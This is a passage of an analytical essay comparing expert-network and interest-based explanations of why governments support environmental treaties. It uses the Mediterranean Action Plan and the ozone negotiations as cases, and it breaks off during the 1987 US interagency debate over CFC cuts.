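# Epistemic communities and state interests as explanations of science-driven treaties

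## Two explanations of why governments act on scientific findings

International environmental agreements are treaties in which states promise to limit a harm that crosses borders, such as acid rain, or one that affects everybody, such as ozone depletion. Scientists are often the first to notice the harm. No higher authority can make states join a treaty, so each government decides for itself what to demand, accept or refuse in the negotiation. Those choices make up the state's position, which is separate from what the government later does at home.

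Governments often respond differently to the same findings. Sprinz (1992), in *Why Countries Support International Environmental Agreements*, describes one such split. The 1985 Helsinki Protocol committed its signatories to cut their sulphur emissions, or the sulphur that drifted across their borders, by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993, but Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, by contrast, won universal support. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, cites research on how British and US regulators assessed the cancer risk of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, as one of many cases in which states reacted differently to evidence that specialists agreed on.

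Two explanations of why governments act on scientific findings appeared in the journal *International Organization* within two years of each other. In the expert-network account, the political scientist Peter Haas argued that networks of experts gain authority inside governments and change what those governments take their interests to be. In the cost-and-vulnerability account, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994) argued in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* that a state's position depends on its exposure to the damage and its cost of preventing it. If Haas is right, someone who wants a treaty should help the relevant experts get positions in ministries, whereas Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's account suggests that spending the same money on research into a cheaper substitute might do more good.

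### Haas: experts who change what governments want

Most theories of international relations assumed that a state knows its interests and how to pursue them. Haas doubted this for technical problems. An official who does not understand what a gas does to the ozone layer cannot tell what the country stands to lose from it, or therefore what the country should want. The official needs someone to explain the problem, and whoever does so gains influence.

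Haas calls the people who explain scientific findings to governments an epistemic community, meaning a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge needed to make policy in that field.

1. Values, which give them a reason to act at all.
2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and therefore about which policies would relieve it.
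3. Tests of validity, meaning criteria of their own for deciding what counts as knowledge in their field.
4. A policy aim, or in Haas's phrase a "common policy enterprise": a set of problems to which they apply their skills, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

A group that lacks one of these traits is usually a more familiar kind of group, such as a profession or an interest group. Economists as a whole share methods and a body of knowledge but not a single set of values, so they are a profession, though the Keynesians among them could be an epistemic community. Campaigners against whaling agree on what they want but not necessarily on how whale populations work, so they are an interest group. A government agency defends its mission and its budget. Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would respond to evidence that undermined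 their causal beliefs. An epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. This test is demanding and hard to apply, since a researcher has to wait for such evidence to appear.

Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists, meet formally or come from several countries, though Haas expects a transnational network to have a stronger and longer influence than a national one. In practice these communities are small. Haas treats consensual knowledge, a finding that the relevant experts and then the negotiating governments accept as settled, as a belief that may or may not be correct. His account concerns the political effect of the experts' agreement.

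That effect comes about in three steps, which Haas calls uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

Officials seek advice when they are uncertain. Haas has in mind problems with many consequences that can be only partly estimated, and problems in which one state's success depends heavily on other states' choices. Officials do not always notice how little they understand, and it often takes a crisis or a failed policy to make them look for help. Sometimes the experts cause the shock themselves, when a scientific report reaches the news and surprises ministers and voters at the same time. At such times leaders cannot tell who their allies will be or which policy will keep them in office, so the usual calculations of power are little use to them. Established procedures may break down as well, and Haas thinks new patterns of action become possible when both power and habit fail as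 guides.

Officials then receive an interpretation, which Haas insists is neither guesswork nor raw data. The experts trace causes and effects, including who would gain or lose from a measure. They show how a remedy in one field could cause trouble in another, and they help draft the policy. They also help define the interests of the state, or of a faction within it, and the whole explanation depends on this role. An expert may tell a minister directly where the country's interest lies, or may explain the problem and let the minister work it out. Experts also narrow politicians' options by declaring some unworkable.

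Haas acknowledges that some politicians ask experts for advice to justify what they already plan to do, and to have someone to blame if it fails. He adds that these experts may still pull policy towards their own goals. That is plausible, but it means we can infer very little from the presence of scientists in a ministry about whether they or the politicians are directing policy.

Institutionalisation makes the experts' influence last. They take posts in national ministries, advisory and regulatory bodies, and the secretariats of international organisations, where they can press their views long after the first alarm has faded. Haas expects them to stay influential until a later crisis casts doubt on their advice. Officials they have persuaded in one country may then try to persuade other governments, so that several countries' positions converge. Haas had developed the idea by studying pollution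 control in the Mediterranean.

Haas calls the research method "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher first identifies the network's members, for instance from names that recur on delegation lists or from the people who draft background papers and brief diplomats. Early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches and interviews show what the members believed before the negotiation began. The researcher then traces what they did and shows their influence on officials at several points in time. The researcher also has to identify credible outcomes that this influence ruled out and test rival explanations of the same decisions. Finally, Haas asks for comparisons between countries or organisations where the network was active and those where it was not, and between the periods before, during and after its activity.

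Haas limits his own claim. He accepts that the distribution of power among states still strongly affects how far any network of experts gets its way. He reads John Ikenberry's study of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, in the same issue of the journal, as a case where experts could agree only on matters at some distance from politics. Agreement among experts can also work against a treaty. In the case of international commodity arrangements, experts learned that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed. Haas also concedes that earlier research had not shown how a reluctant state comes to accept a causal claim that conflicts with its own idea of its interest, and those who believe that interests drive treaties will start from this gap.

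### Sprinz and Vaahtoranta: exposure and price

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta start from a self-interested government that weighs a treaty's benefits against its costs. The benefit is the damage the treaty spares the country, so they first measure ecological vulnerability, which is how much damage the state suffers from the environmental problem. They then consider abatement cost, which is what the state must spend or forgo to reduce the harmful activity. In their 1994 article, they count only the resources that a government's position would commit it to, exclude the damage itself, and express the cost as a share of national income so that large and small economies can be compared by relative effort.

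They rate each state as high or low on both measures, which yields four classes.

| | Low ecological vulnerability | High ecological vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers get the most benefit for their money and should demand the strictest rules. Draggers get the least and should resist them. Intermediates and bystanders fall in between. An intermediate badly wants the damage to stop but finds the remedy expensive, while a bystander could easily pay for it but has little to gain. The model does not rank intermediates against bystanders.

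The classes divide states that the usual split between Western and developing countries would group together. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) points to the climate negotiations, where most developing countries doubted the need to act but the small island states, which were exposed to rising seas, did not. Among the rich countries, the United States differed from the others, citing high abatement costs and scientific uncertainty.

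Part of the model comes from the German political scientist Volker von Prittwitz, whose work is summarised in *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors* (Sprinz 1992). Prittwitz saw a country's aggregate interest as a combination of the interests of three groups: those who profit from polluting, those whom the pollution harms, and third parties who sell abatement equipment or substitutes. The sellers need the problem to exist and governments to want to fight it. The table has no separate column for them, but they still matter because a country whose firms have a substitute to sell has a commercial reason to favour strict rules.

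Some scholars would have kept abatement cost and dropped vulnerability. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that cost alone makes it hard to explain why any country accepts an expensive remedy. But how to measure harm is less settled than that reply suggests. In a 1988 study of North Sea pollution that Sprinz reviews, Sætevik found that the balance between the pollution a country sent out and the pollution it received explained its position better than its ecological vulnerability did.

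An example with invented numbers shows how the classes work. Three states with equal-sized economies negotiate a ban on an industrial chemical. Coastland and Delta are both exposed to harm from the chemical, but Coastland uses little of it and Delta uses a lot. Highland also uses a lot but suffers little harm. All figures are percentages of annual national income, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. Then a chemist finds a substitute that halves the cost of the ban.

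| Invented state | Damage the ban would prevent | Abatement cost | Class | Cost with the substitute | New class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastland | 0.9 | 0.3 | Pusher | 0.15 | Pusher |
| Delta | 0.8 | 0.8 | Intermediate | 0.4 | Pusher |
| Highland | 0.1 | 0.9 | Dragger | 0.45 | Bystander |

Two of the three states have changed class, although nobody has learned anything new about the damage. Delta would have broken even under the ban but now gains 0.4, so it should start to demand it. Highland's loss falls from 0.8 to 0.35, which gives it less reason to fight. The substitute also makes it feasible to win Highland's consent with a side payment, which is money, equipment or technology that a state receives in return for its support. Before the substitute, compensating Highland would have taken 0.8, more than Coastland's whole gain of 0.6, and Delta had nothing to contribute. Coastland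 now gains 0.75 and could cover Highland's loss alone.

The result depends on the fixed cut-off of 0.5. If "high" means above the average of the three states, halving every cost also halves the average, and all three states keep their labels. This matters for real tests because Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measure states relative to the others in the same pollution problem, sometimes with thresholds and sometimes with averages. To address this, they suggest a common standard, averaged over many pollution problems, that would stay the same when one problem becomes cheaper to solve. They also warn that the classes are less reliable when the states differ little from one another, since small errors can then move a state into a different class.

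### What each account is for

The two accounts partly answer different questions. Haas mainly wants to explain why a government comes to want something it did not want before, and also why a treaty's rules cover certain substances and take a certain form. He complains that theories based on the structure of power explain little about a treaty's content. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta mainly want to explain why states differ in the same negotiation. In an abstract of their paper, they call their model a "partial answer", and Sprinz reports their view that domestic factors might be necessary to explain why some crucial countries changed position.

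A researcher cannot simply use both accounts, because each offers an explanation of why a particular government acted when it did. Haas's method also calls for comparisons between countries, and the other model can explain change through falling abatement costs.

The two explanations also overlap more in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's 2002 restatement than they did in 1994. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta now accept that vulnerability may not be enough to make a government act, and that officials respond to a risk as they have come to understand it through science. A country's perceived vulnerability can therefore change while the environment stays the same. They suggest that China would favour greenhouse gas cuts much more strongly if it came to see rising seas as a graver threat to its low-lying coast. This is sensible, but it means that a government that acts after a new scientific finding no longer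 counts as evidence against the model.

The remaining dispute is whether it matters who reads a study and where that person works. Suppose, in the invented example, that a new study finds the chemical costs Highland 0.7 a year, not 0.1. With the substitute on the market, Highland becomes a pusher. Suppose also that a fourth state, Upland, has the same damage and cost as Highland, but only Highland has members of the expert network in its environment ministry. The model puts the two states in the same class, so they should take much the same position. Haas would expect Highland to move sooner or further, because someone in the ministry can tell the minister what the study means for the country.

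### Observations that could separate them

Real negotiations do not supply twins like Highland and Upland. Four kinds of evidence come closest.

1. *Whether a shift follows new findings or new substitutes.* A government that changes position soon after a finding, while abatement costs stand still, behaves as Haas would expect. One that sits through years of findings and moves when a substitute reaches the market behaves as Sprinz and Vaahtoranta would expect. The second pattern is the more telling of the two, because a finding can also work by raising perceived vulnerability. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta claim just such a case for their own side: West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered. Timing can mislead in the other direction as well, if firms develop a substitute because they already expect the experts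 to win.

2. *Whether support tracks the experts' posts or the costs.* Among states with similar damage and similar costs, Haas's account implies stronger support where members of the network hold advisory or regulatory posts. On the cost-and-vulnerability account the posts should make no difference once the researcher has allowed for damage and cost. The order of events is important here, because a government that already wants a treaty may appoint scientists who agree with it. Hickmann goes further and argues that national interests considerably influence scientific knowledge itself. Haas has a counterexample from the ozone case, in which atmospheric scientists on a company's payroll held to their findings against the company's immediate economic needs. Even so, an appointment counts for Haas only if it came before the change of position, and preferably for some unrelated reason.

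3. *Whether a state moves against its earlier stated interest.* If a government has said on record that a ban would harm the country, and then supports the ban at the same cost and with the same estimate of damage, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta have no ready explanation. Haas has one, provided the record shows experts persuading officials that they had misjudged the country's interest. The researcher has to rule out a side payment first, and also a domestic firm that has quietly acquired a substitute to sell. The earlier statement needs some care too, since negotiators have reason to exaggerate their costs.

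4. *Whether support survives the experts' loss of access.* A new government may dismiss its advisers or close the office where they worked. If the state's position rests on damage and cost, it should hold. If it rests on the experts, it should weaken, though perhaps slowly, because by then they may have written their views into laws and into the routines of an international secretariat, and Haas expects cooperation to outlast its original causes in that way. Survival is therefore weak evidence for Sprinz and Vaahtoranta. A collapse of support while damage and cost stay the same would be strong evidence for Haas.

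## The Mediterranean Action Plan: scientists inside ministries

The Mediterranean Action Plan is a programme of research, planning and treaty-making that most Mediterranean countries adopted in 1975 to deal with pollution of the sea they share. Haas developed the expert-network account by studying this case in a 1989 article, *Do Regimes Matter?*, and a 1990 book, *Saving the Mediterranean*. In this literature, a regime is the set of rules and institutions that states agree on for a particular problem. Agreement on this regime was unlikely because the participants included rivals, such as Greece and Turkey, and Israel and several Arab states, and because the poorer members had reason to fear that protecting the sea would hold back their industries.

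### The plan and its first four protocols

Officials had very little information about the Mediterranean when they began to worry about it in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They could see the oil, which washed up on beaches as tar balls, and about a fifth of the world's oil traffic passed through the sea. Scientific meetings then revealed many more pollutants, the most important of which came from the land. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organisation drafted a treaty in 1974, but later that year the governments asked the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), then only two years old, to lead the work. UNEP brought in forty marine experts from the region, and the plan they helped to write went well beyond oil.

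The plan's research programme, known as Med Pol, was to measure the pollution and train scientists for that work. A planning programme studied how economic growth around the coast would affect the sea. The legal part was the Barcelona Convention of 1976, which names the main sources of pollution and leaves the rules to separate protocols. Governments had signed four of these by 1982.

| Protocol | Signed | In force | What it asks of states |
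|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping from ships and aircraft | 1976 | 1978 | Ban the dumping of some substances, such as mercury, and require permits for others |
| Emergencies | 1976 | 1978 | Warn each other of oil spills and cooperate in the clean-up |
| Land-based sources | 1980 | 1983 | Eliminate or strictly limit certain pollutants from coastal outfalls, rivers and the air |
| Specially protected areas | 1982 | 1986 | Set up parks and protect historic sites (encouragement only) |

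The two protocols of 1976 dealt with dangers that anyone on a beach could see, and they overlapped with international shipping law, though several Mediterranean states had not accepted that law. The protocol on land-based sources matters more for the expert-network account, because governments could not see for themselves how much pollution came from each source. An early Med Pol study estimated that up to 80 per cent of it came from the land. This was a quick calculation made without real measurements, and errors in the report later led to its withdrawal, but by then its main conclusion had alarmed the governments. Haas's account allows for this, because it does not require consensual knowledge to be correct.

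Sewage treatment, a large part of the remedy, would require an estimated investment of $10 billion to $15 billion.

### Algeria, and the countries Haas set beside it

For the 1989 study, Haas carried out more than ninety interviews. He compared countries by how firmly members of the epistemic community had established themselves in the environment ministry, how strongly the government supported the plan, and what it did at home.

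The mechanism is easiest to follow in Algeria. In the early 1970s President Houari Boumediene declared that he was against improving the environment if it meant less bread for Algerians, and in 1976 his government stayed away from the Barcelona conference that adopted the convention. Algeria took these positions because it thought pollution control could harm its industry and would bring little benefit.

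During Med Pol's first phase, from 1975 to 1980, UNEP directed most of the programme's resources to the countries with the least scientific capacity, and Algerian marine scientists received equipment and training. They could now measure the pollution off their own coast, which few people in the country could do before. According to Haas, they took their findings to the government and pressed for controls. It presumably helped that the figures were Algerian, because a minister could not dismiss them as a European complaint. Algeria joined the convention in 1981, ratified the protocol on land-based sources in 1983, and passed a general law on environmental protection the same year.

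A government that had publicly called environmental protection a threat to its people's bread had accepted a treaty aimed at its own factories and sewers. This is close to the kind of reversal that is hard to explain with Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's model. But Boumediene died in December 1978, and his successor, Chadli Bendjedid, cared less for heavy industry. A cabinet less attached to steelworks and refineries would have found the protocol easier to accept whatever its marine scientists reported. The dates are consistent with both explanations, and Haas's interviews are so important because only evidence of who persuaded or overruled whom inside the government can distinguish between them.

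Egypt, also a developing country, followed a similar course. Its marine scientists benefited from the plan's money and contacts, experts gained a foothold in the environmental administration, and the government became one of the plan's firmer supporters.

Italy had far more science than either country, but it had no environment ministry until 1986. For the plan's first decade, Italian experts therefore had no such ministry to work from, as their colleagues elsewhere did, and Haas links Italy's slow response to this. If good laboratories and national wealth were enough, Italy should have been well ahead of Algeria. Countries with hardly any scientific base had no experts to put in a ministry, and their governments took little part in the plan.

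France had laboratories, money and an environment ministry, but its foreign ministry kept control of policy towards the plan. This also affected the research. According to a passage from *Saving the Mediterranean* quoted in Kütting (2000), *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*, the members completed two of the thirteen early Med Pol projects they had agreed on by 1976. Haas reports that France withheld funds from studies whose results might have weakened its position in the talks on land-based pollution, where governments were arguing over which pollutants and routes into the sea to cover. One of the unfinished studies concerned airborne pollution. The protocol eventually covered both rivers and the atmosphere, so withholding the money did not keep those routes out of the treaty.

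France does not fit a simple version of the expert-network account, because it was also a leading backer of the plan and a major source of its research money. A state could evidently support the treaty for diplomatic reasons without its experts in charge. Their lack of control seems to have affected what France wanted the treaty to contain more than whether it wanted one. This is compatible with Haas's account, which aims to explain the content of treaties as well as their existence. But a researcher who recorded only signatures and ratifications would miss this effect.

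The comparison has another weakness that better interviews would not fix. Algeria, Italy and France differ in wealth, political system, industry and coastline as well as in who runs the environment ministry. With so few countries and so many differences, the experts' position can coincide with a government's support partly by chance.

### Power in the bureaucracy more than persuasion

Haas found that the scientists won mostly through the bureaucratic power their knowledge gave them, and only to a small extent by convincing ministers.

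An official in a small environment agency illustrates the difference. The ministers above him have no opinion about cadmium in mussels, but he can read the monitoring reports, knows the people at UNEP, and has been to the last three meetings. So he drafts the country's instructions for the next meeting and then travels there to carry them out. At home he is the one who knows what the treaty requires of a chemical works, which gives him a new argument against the ministry of industry. Outside money for laboratories and training strengthens his position further. Policy changes because a different part of the government now makes it, even if the rest of the cabinet has not changed its mind.

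This finding sharpens the disagreement with Sprinz and Vaahtoranta. The later version of their model, which includes perceived vulnerability, can easily account for persuasion. It has more trouble explaining why a country's position changes when marine biologists take charge of the policy but its leaders perceive the same damage as before. The model treats the state as a single actor that weighs costs and benefits, but if Haas is right about Algeria and Egypt, the outcome depended on which office weighed them.

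Support that depends on an agency's control of policy is also more fragile than support won by persuasion. A minister who has changed her mind will take the new belief to her next post, whereas an agency can lose its control in a single reorganisation. Haas expects experts to entrench themselves in laws and secretariats, and this matters much more if they have not persuaded anyone.

### The explanations Haas rejects

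Haas rejects coercion, one of the explanations that most political scientists would have tried first. If France, the dominant power in the region, had forced the plan on its neighbours, the rules should have covered mainly the pollutants that concerned France, and support should have faded as French dominance declined. Instead, support grew, both among weaker states and in France itself. The rich northern countries did not dictate terms to the south either. The negotiations ended in compromises that gave each side part of what it wanted.

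Haas gives little weight to public opinion. Algeria was a one-party state whose leaders faced no competitive elections. Voter pressure was hard to judge in the democracies, too. *Environment*, his later chapter on pollution treaties, describes politicians who did not know which domestic groups would support environmental protection and which would oppose it. He thinks this ignorance made them bolder, and that they would probably not have taken the risk if they had foreseen how much industry would object.

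The last rival explanation is anticipated benefit, meaning that each government expected a cleaner sea to be worth the money. It is the closest to the cost-and-vulnerability account. In the same chapter, Haas replies that officials in the early 1970s were "genuinely unaware" of which pollutants their countries were emitting, how concentrated these were in the sea, what they did to human health, and what to do about them. Without this knowledge, officials could hardly have calculated the benefit of a cleaner sea.

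The reply is convincing for cadmium and pesticides but less so for sewage and oil, which people could see and smell. Hotel owners did not need a marine chemist to know that a filthy beach drives guests away. The 1986 article *Mediterranean Sea Becoming Cleaner* reports heavy spending between 1975 and 1985 on water supply and sewers in 181 communities on Spain's Mediterranean coast. In southern Cyprus, it describes brightly painted rubbish drums every hundred yards along the beach and proper toilets for families who come for the day. A country would do much of this to protect its income from visitors, with or without an epistemic community.

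Tourism therefore gave some states high ecological vulnerability. But Haas reports that the industry vigorously opposed any public admission of risk, contrary to what the model might lead one to expect. Hotels wanted clean water but did not want the government to announce that the water was dirty, and a minister who listened only to them might well have done nothing. Tourism is also least useful for explaining Algeria's change of position, which Haas most needs to explain, because Algeria had little beach tourism to protect.

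### Equipment, ministries and an easy test

Haas calls the Mediterranean a "most expected case" for an explanation based on knowledge. The problem was technical, governments knew almost nothing about it, and a UN agency was funding scientists to give them influence. If experts could not change policy under these conditions, they could probably not do it anywhere, so a failure would have damaged the theory badly, while a success supports it only modestly. The case shows that experts can change a government's position, but not how often they do when the problem is better understood or the opposing industry is stronger.

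The explanation is also somewhat circular. The region had practically no marine science base in the early 1970s, and the southern countries had the least. Many of the scientists who later pressed governments to comply with the plan had received their instruments and training through it. So for Algeria or Egypt, it is hard to describe the network as an independent cause that existed before the treaty and produced it. In those countries, Haas documents a treaty programme that created its own supporters, which is perhaps a more useful finding for someone designing a treaty.

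The equipment may have been a side payment, since UNEP gave it to Algeria and Algeria then changed its position. Rich countries later paid developing ones openly under the ozone regime. But laboratory instruments matter little to a finance ministry facing a share of a multi-billion-dollar bill for sewage works. The instruments also went to scientists, who gained from them personally and professionally, while cities and state industries bore the cost of compliance. If the equipment was a payment, it went to one faction within the state and worked by strengthening that faction, which is the mechanism Haas describes.

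A country that received generous help from UNEP but whose scientists stayed outside the government would settle the matter. If it came to support the plan as firmly as Algeria did, the equipment alone was enough to persuade it. Haas's countries without a scientific base cannot provide this test, because they had few scientists to equip.

Earlier concern about pollution may also explain both the ministries and the treaties, since a government that already worries about pollution is more likely to found an environment ministry, staff it with ecologists and ratify treaties. The timing of the 1972 UN conference on the human environment in Stockholm gives Haas a partial answer. According to Haas, the conference obliged most governments to name a body to report on national environmental problems. An office created to meet that requirement is about as close as one can get to an office founded for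 reasons unrelated to the Mediterranean.

But the Stockholm conference explains only why such offices existed, not why some gained power and budgets while others did little more than handle correspondence, or why Italy waited fourteen years to create a ministry. Haas's comparison depends on these differences, and a government's prior interest in the environment could have produced them. Algeria is again his best evidence, because its government had plainly declared its lack of interest.

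The account has become part of the plan's own history. Plan Bleu (2018), the plan's research centre in France, cites Haas when describing scientists' role in the plan's origins. This shows that the people who run the plan like the account, but it does not test whether the account is correct.

### What the governments had promised

How much we can learn from a government's change of position depends on what the government gives up by changing. Kütting argues that scholars mistook cooperation for success and never asked whether the rules could clean up the sea. Skjaerseth (1996) raised a similar doubt in the subtitle of *The twentieth anniversary of the Mediterranean Action Plan*, asking whether there was reason to celebrate.

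Kütting's evidence comes largely from the protocols. Oil was the designers' chief worry in the 1970s, but the first two protocols, one on deliberate dumping and the other on accidents, did not cover the oil that tankers routinely discharge when they load and unload. The protocol on land-based sources contains no emission limits and asks states only to adopt guidelines on them progressively. At Genoa in 1985, the members set ten targets for the following decade, including sewage plants for every city of more than 100,000 people. Kütting notes that these targets were often quoted but that none became part of the plan's law.

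This criticism concerns the treaty's effect rather than why governments take the positions they take, but it still matters here because a protocol without limits commits a state to very little. Even a dragger could ratify such a text to keep good relations with its neighbours, and Algeria's ratification in 1983 would then show a wish for good relations more than a change of interest. The sewage estimate suggests that interests did change, because treatment works on that scale were expensive to build. But it is hard to know how much governments would have built anyway for their own swimmers and hotel guests.

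The protocol on offshore oil and gas is a rough test of the two explanations. An organised and wealthy industry stood to pay for it and took a large part in the negotiations, which lasted nearly ten years. Nine members signed the protocol in 1994, but it did not enter into force until 2011. The dumping and emergency protocols had entered into force two years after signature, and the one on land-based sources after three. By 1994 the experts had been in the secretariat and many ministries for most of two decades, so on Haas's account their influence should have been at its height. Higher costs explain the delay better. But this is only one protocol, and the break-up of Yugoslavia had also complicated the membership.

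Kütting's second argument directly contradicts the expert-network account. If a stronger scientific base led to more influence on policy, Med Pol should have had considerable influence by the 1980s, when over a hundred institutions were working in it. She finds that its results led to publications and technical reports but no action. Even the list of substances in the protocol on land-based sources came from European Community law and the rules of a commission for the north-east Atlantic. This seriously weakens the claim that the region's experts shaped the treaty's content, but it does less damage to Haas's finding about bureaucratic power. A scientist who runs the environment agency can push for a protocol without using Med Pol's measurements, and a busy official with colleagues in Brussels would be likely to borrow a ready-made list.

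Frantzi and Lovett (2008), in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, examined the plan's monitoring data and policy documents and interviewed scientists. They concluded that Haas's theory explains how the plan came about but not how it operated by the time of their study. A companion article, Frantzi (2008), *What determines the institutional performance of environmental regimes?*, found that the plan's institutions were successful at the start but inadequate later. Both findings are hard to reconcile with Haas's expectation that experts, once they hold official posts, will keep their influence until a crisis discredits them. No such crisis occurred in the Mediterranean. The scientists' influence, which had helped start the cooperation, appears to have declined anyway, yet the governments stayed and kept meeting. In 1995 they rewrote the convention and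 widened its scope to sustainable development. Their continued cooperation is compatible both with Haas's view that institutions persist by habit and with the view that governments saw no reason to leave a plan that cost them so little.

It is hard to establish whether the sea became cleaner. In his later chapter Haas credits the plan with reversing much of the sea's decline. Kütting considers the plan a political success but not an environmental one, though she infers this from the rules and the organisation and presents no measurements of the water. By 1993 Med Pol had gathered around 10,000 samples for trace elements such as metals and some 4,000 for chlorinated compounds, taken from fish and other sea life at hundreds of stations, but they support no obvious conclusion about whether the sea had improved. Even a clear trend would not show how much of it the plan had caused, since cleaner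 industrial processes and other laws also affected pollution in those years.

In *Climate change, environmental degradation, renewable energy*, Mason looks back over four decades and describes modest gains from coordinated management, but warns that urban growth and tourism threaten to overwhelm them. Tourism once gave governments a reason to clean the beaches, and it is now a large part of the pressure on the coast.

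## The ozone treaties explained by a network of scientists

The treaties that protect the ozone layer are the best-known case of governments acting on a scientific warning. They are a harder test of the expert-network account than the Mediterranean was. The chemicals at issue, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), were used in spray cans, refrigerators, insulating foam and circuit-board cleaning, and large companies with good connections in government made them. Haas nevertheless argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and officials helped determine when and how strictly governments limited CFCs.

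### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. It makes up less than one part per million of the atmosphere, and most of it lies more than six miles up. There it absorbs a band of ultraviolet light, UV-B, that damages DNA and can cause cancer.

CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground. This made them safe to handle, but it also means that neither rain nor chemistry removes them from the lower air. They rise slowly into the stratosphere, where they stay for decades and in some cases for more than a century. Strong ultraviolet light eventually splits them and releases chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

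Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. In the second, a loose oxygen atom frees the chlorine, and the cycle starts again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The long delay matters for policy because by the time a government can measure the loss, the CFCs that will cause the next few decades of damage are already in the air.

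Scientists discovered the danger by accident, as Benedick (2005), the former chief US negotiator, recounts in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out the chlorine cycle while studying emissions from NASA rockets, but they thought the stratosphere held very little free chlorine. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland realised that CFCs would carry it there.

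### From hypothesis to phase-out

| Date | Event | What scientists knew | What the main governments wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | CFCs should destroy ozone; nobody had measured a loss | No international talks until a UNEP meeting in 1977 |
| 1978 | The United States bans most CFC aerosols | Still only a prediction | Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps; the European Community chose a cap on production capacity, adopted in 1980 |
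| March 1985 | Vienna Convention: joint research, no limits on CFCs | Models gave conflicting forecasts | The United States favoured an aerosol ban; the Community defended its cap |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | Spring ozone about 40 per cent below the 1960s level; no proof of the cause | Britain still opposed strict controls |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol: a freeze, then cuts of 50 per cent by 1999 | Models forecast future losses; the cause of the hole was still open | The United States sought long-term cuts of up to 95 per cent; the Community, Japan and the Soviet Union resisted a second round of cuts |
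| March 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel reports | Losses of 1.7 to 3 per cent over the Northern Hemisphere; CFCs to blame for the hole | The head of the US environment agency called for a full phase-out in September, and the Community agreed to one in March 1989 |
| June 1990 | London amendments: phase-out, more chemicals, a fund for poorer countries | Chlorine had to fall by about a third for Antarctic ozone to recover | Industrial states accepted a phase-out; poorer states wanted help with the cost |

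In the first decade, a good hypothesis was not enough to produce a lasting cut in CFC production. New uses for CFCs more than made up for the aerosol bans, and by 1984 US and world production had both passed their earlier levels (Parson 1993, *Protecting the Ozone Layer*). Companies had also stopped looking for substitutes.

The ozone hole shows how much can depend on who presents a finding. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, recall that Japanese scientists published the first report of seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica in 1984 but did not see its significance or take it to policymakers. Scientists who worked closely with policymakers had not expected a hole and were not following the Antarctic reports. After the British paper came out in 1985, its co-author Joseph Farman organised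 news conferences and blamed CFCs with more confidence than his evidence allowed, and the hole soon became widely known.

This fits Haas's view that someone must interpret data before they have a political effect. But Farman held no ministry post and reached the public through the press, and his own government was among the last to be convinced.

### The members and their posts

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) draws on more than thirty-five interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters, and on files from UNEP and the US State Department. Haas describes the community as atmospheric scientists and "concerned policymakers" who pushed for limits on CFCs. A chart by UCLouvain, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists the members according to Haas.

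- At UNEP, the executive director, Mostafa Tolba, who was a microbiologist, and Peter Usher, a British meteorologist in its atmosphere programme.
- At the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), its head, Lee Thomas, and officials in its air and international offices.
- At the State Department, John Negroponte, who ran the bureau for oceans, environment and science, and his deputy, Richard Benedick.
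- At NASA, Stolarski and the British atmospheric physicist Robert Watson.
- In universities and institutes, Rowland, Molina, Cicerone, Michael McElroy and Steve Wofsy in the United States, Paul Crutzen in West Germany and Farman in Britain.

Members of the network therefore ran the UN agency that convened the talks, helped write the American position, and led the American delegation, which gave the network about as much access as any network could have.

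The list includes Thomas, Negroponte and Benedick, who were officials and not atmospheric scientists. If the community includes officials who favoured controls, it is partly true by definition that the community influenced American policy. To avoid a circular argument, Haas has to show that these officials took their view of the problem from the scientists, and that they did not get their posts because the government already wanted a treaty.

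The second condition seems to hold for Benedick, one of the treaty's strongest advocates, who came to the job because he had lost an unrelated policy dispute. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1989, Volume XLI* records that he was in charge of population policy until 1984, when the White House defeated the State Department in a fight over foreign aid and he asked for another assignment. The next year the Secretary of State made him chief ozone negotiator.

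### The fight inside the American government

In November 1986 the State Department approved the American delegation's aims. According to a document in the Reagan Library (2024), the delegation was to seek an early freeze, then scheduled cuts that might reach 95 per cent, with regular scientific reviews that could tighten or loosen the schedule.

The Interior Department, the budget office and several others soon opposed the State Department and the EPA, according to declassified records published in *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (National Security Archive, 2024). In February 1987 Paul Gigot, then on the White House domestic policy staff, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. The opponents objected most to a second cut of 30 per cent, which would follow a first cut of 20 per cent. The State Department and the EPA thought a treaty with only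 the first cut might be worse than none, because people would believe that governments had dealt with the problem.

On 18 June Reagan heard both sides and wrote in his diary that he did not have the answers. Six days later he initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported.

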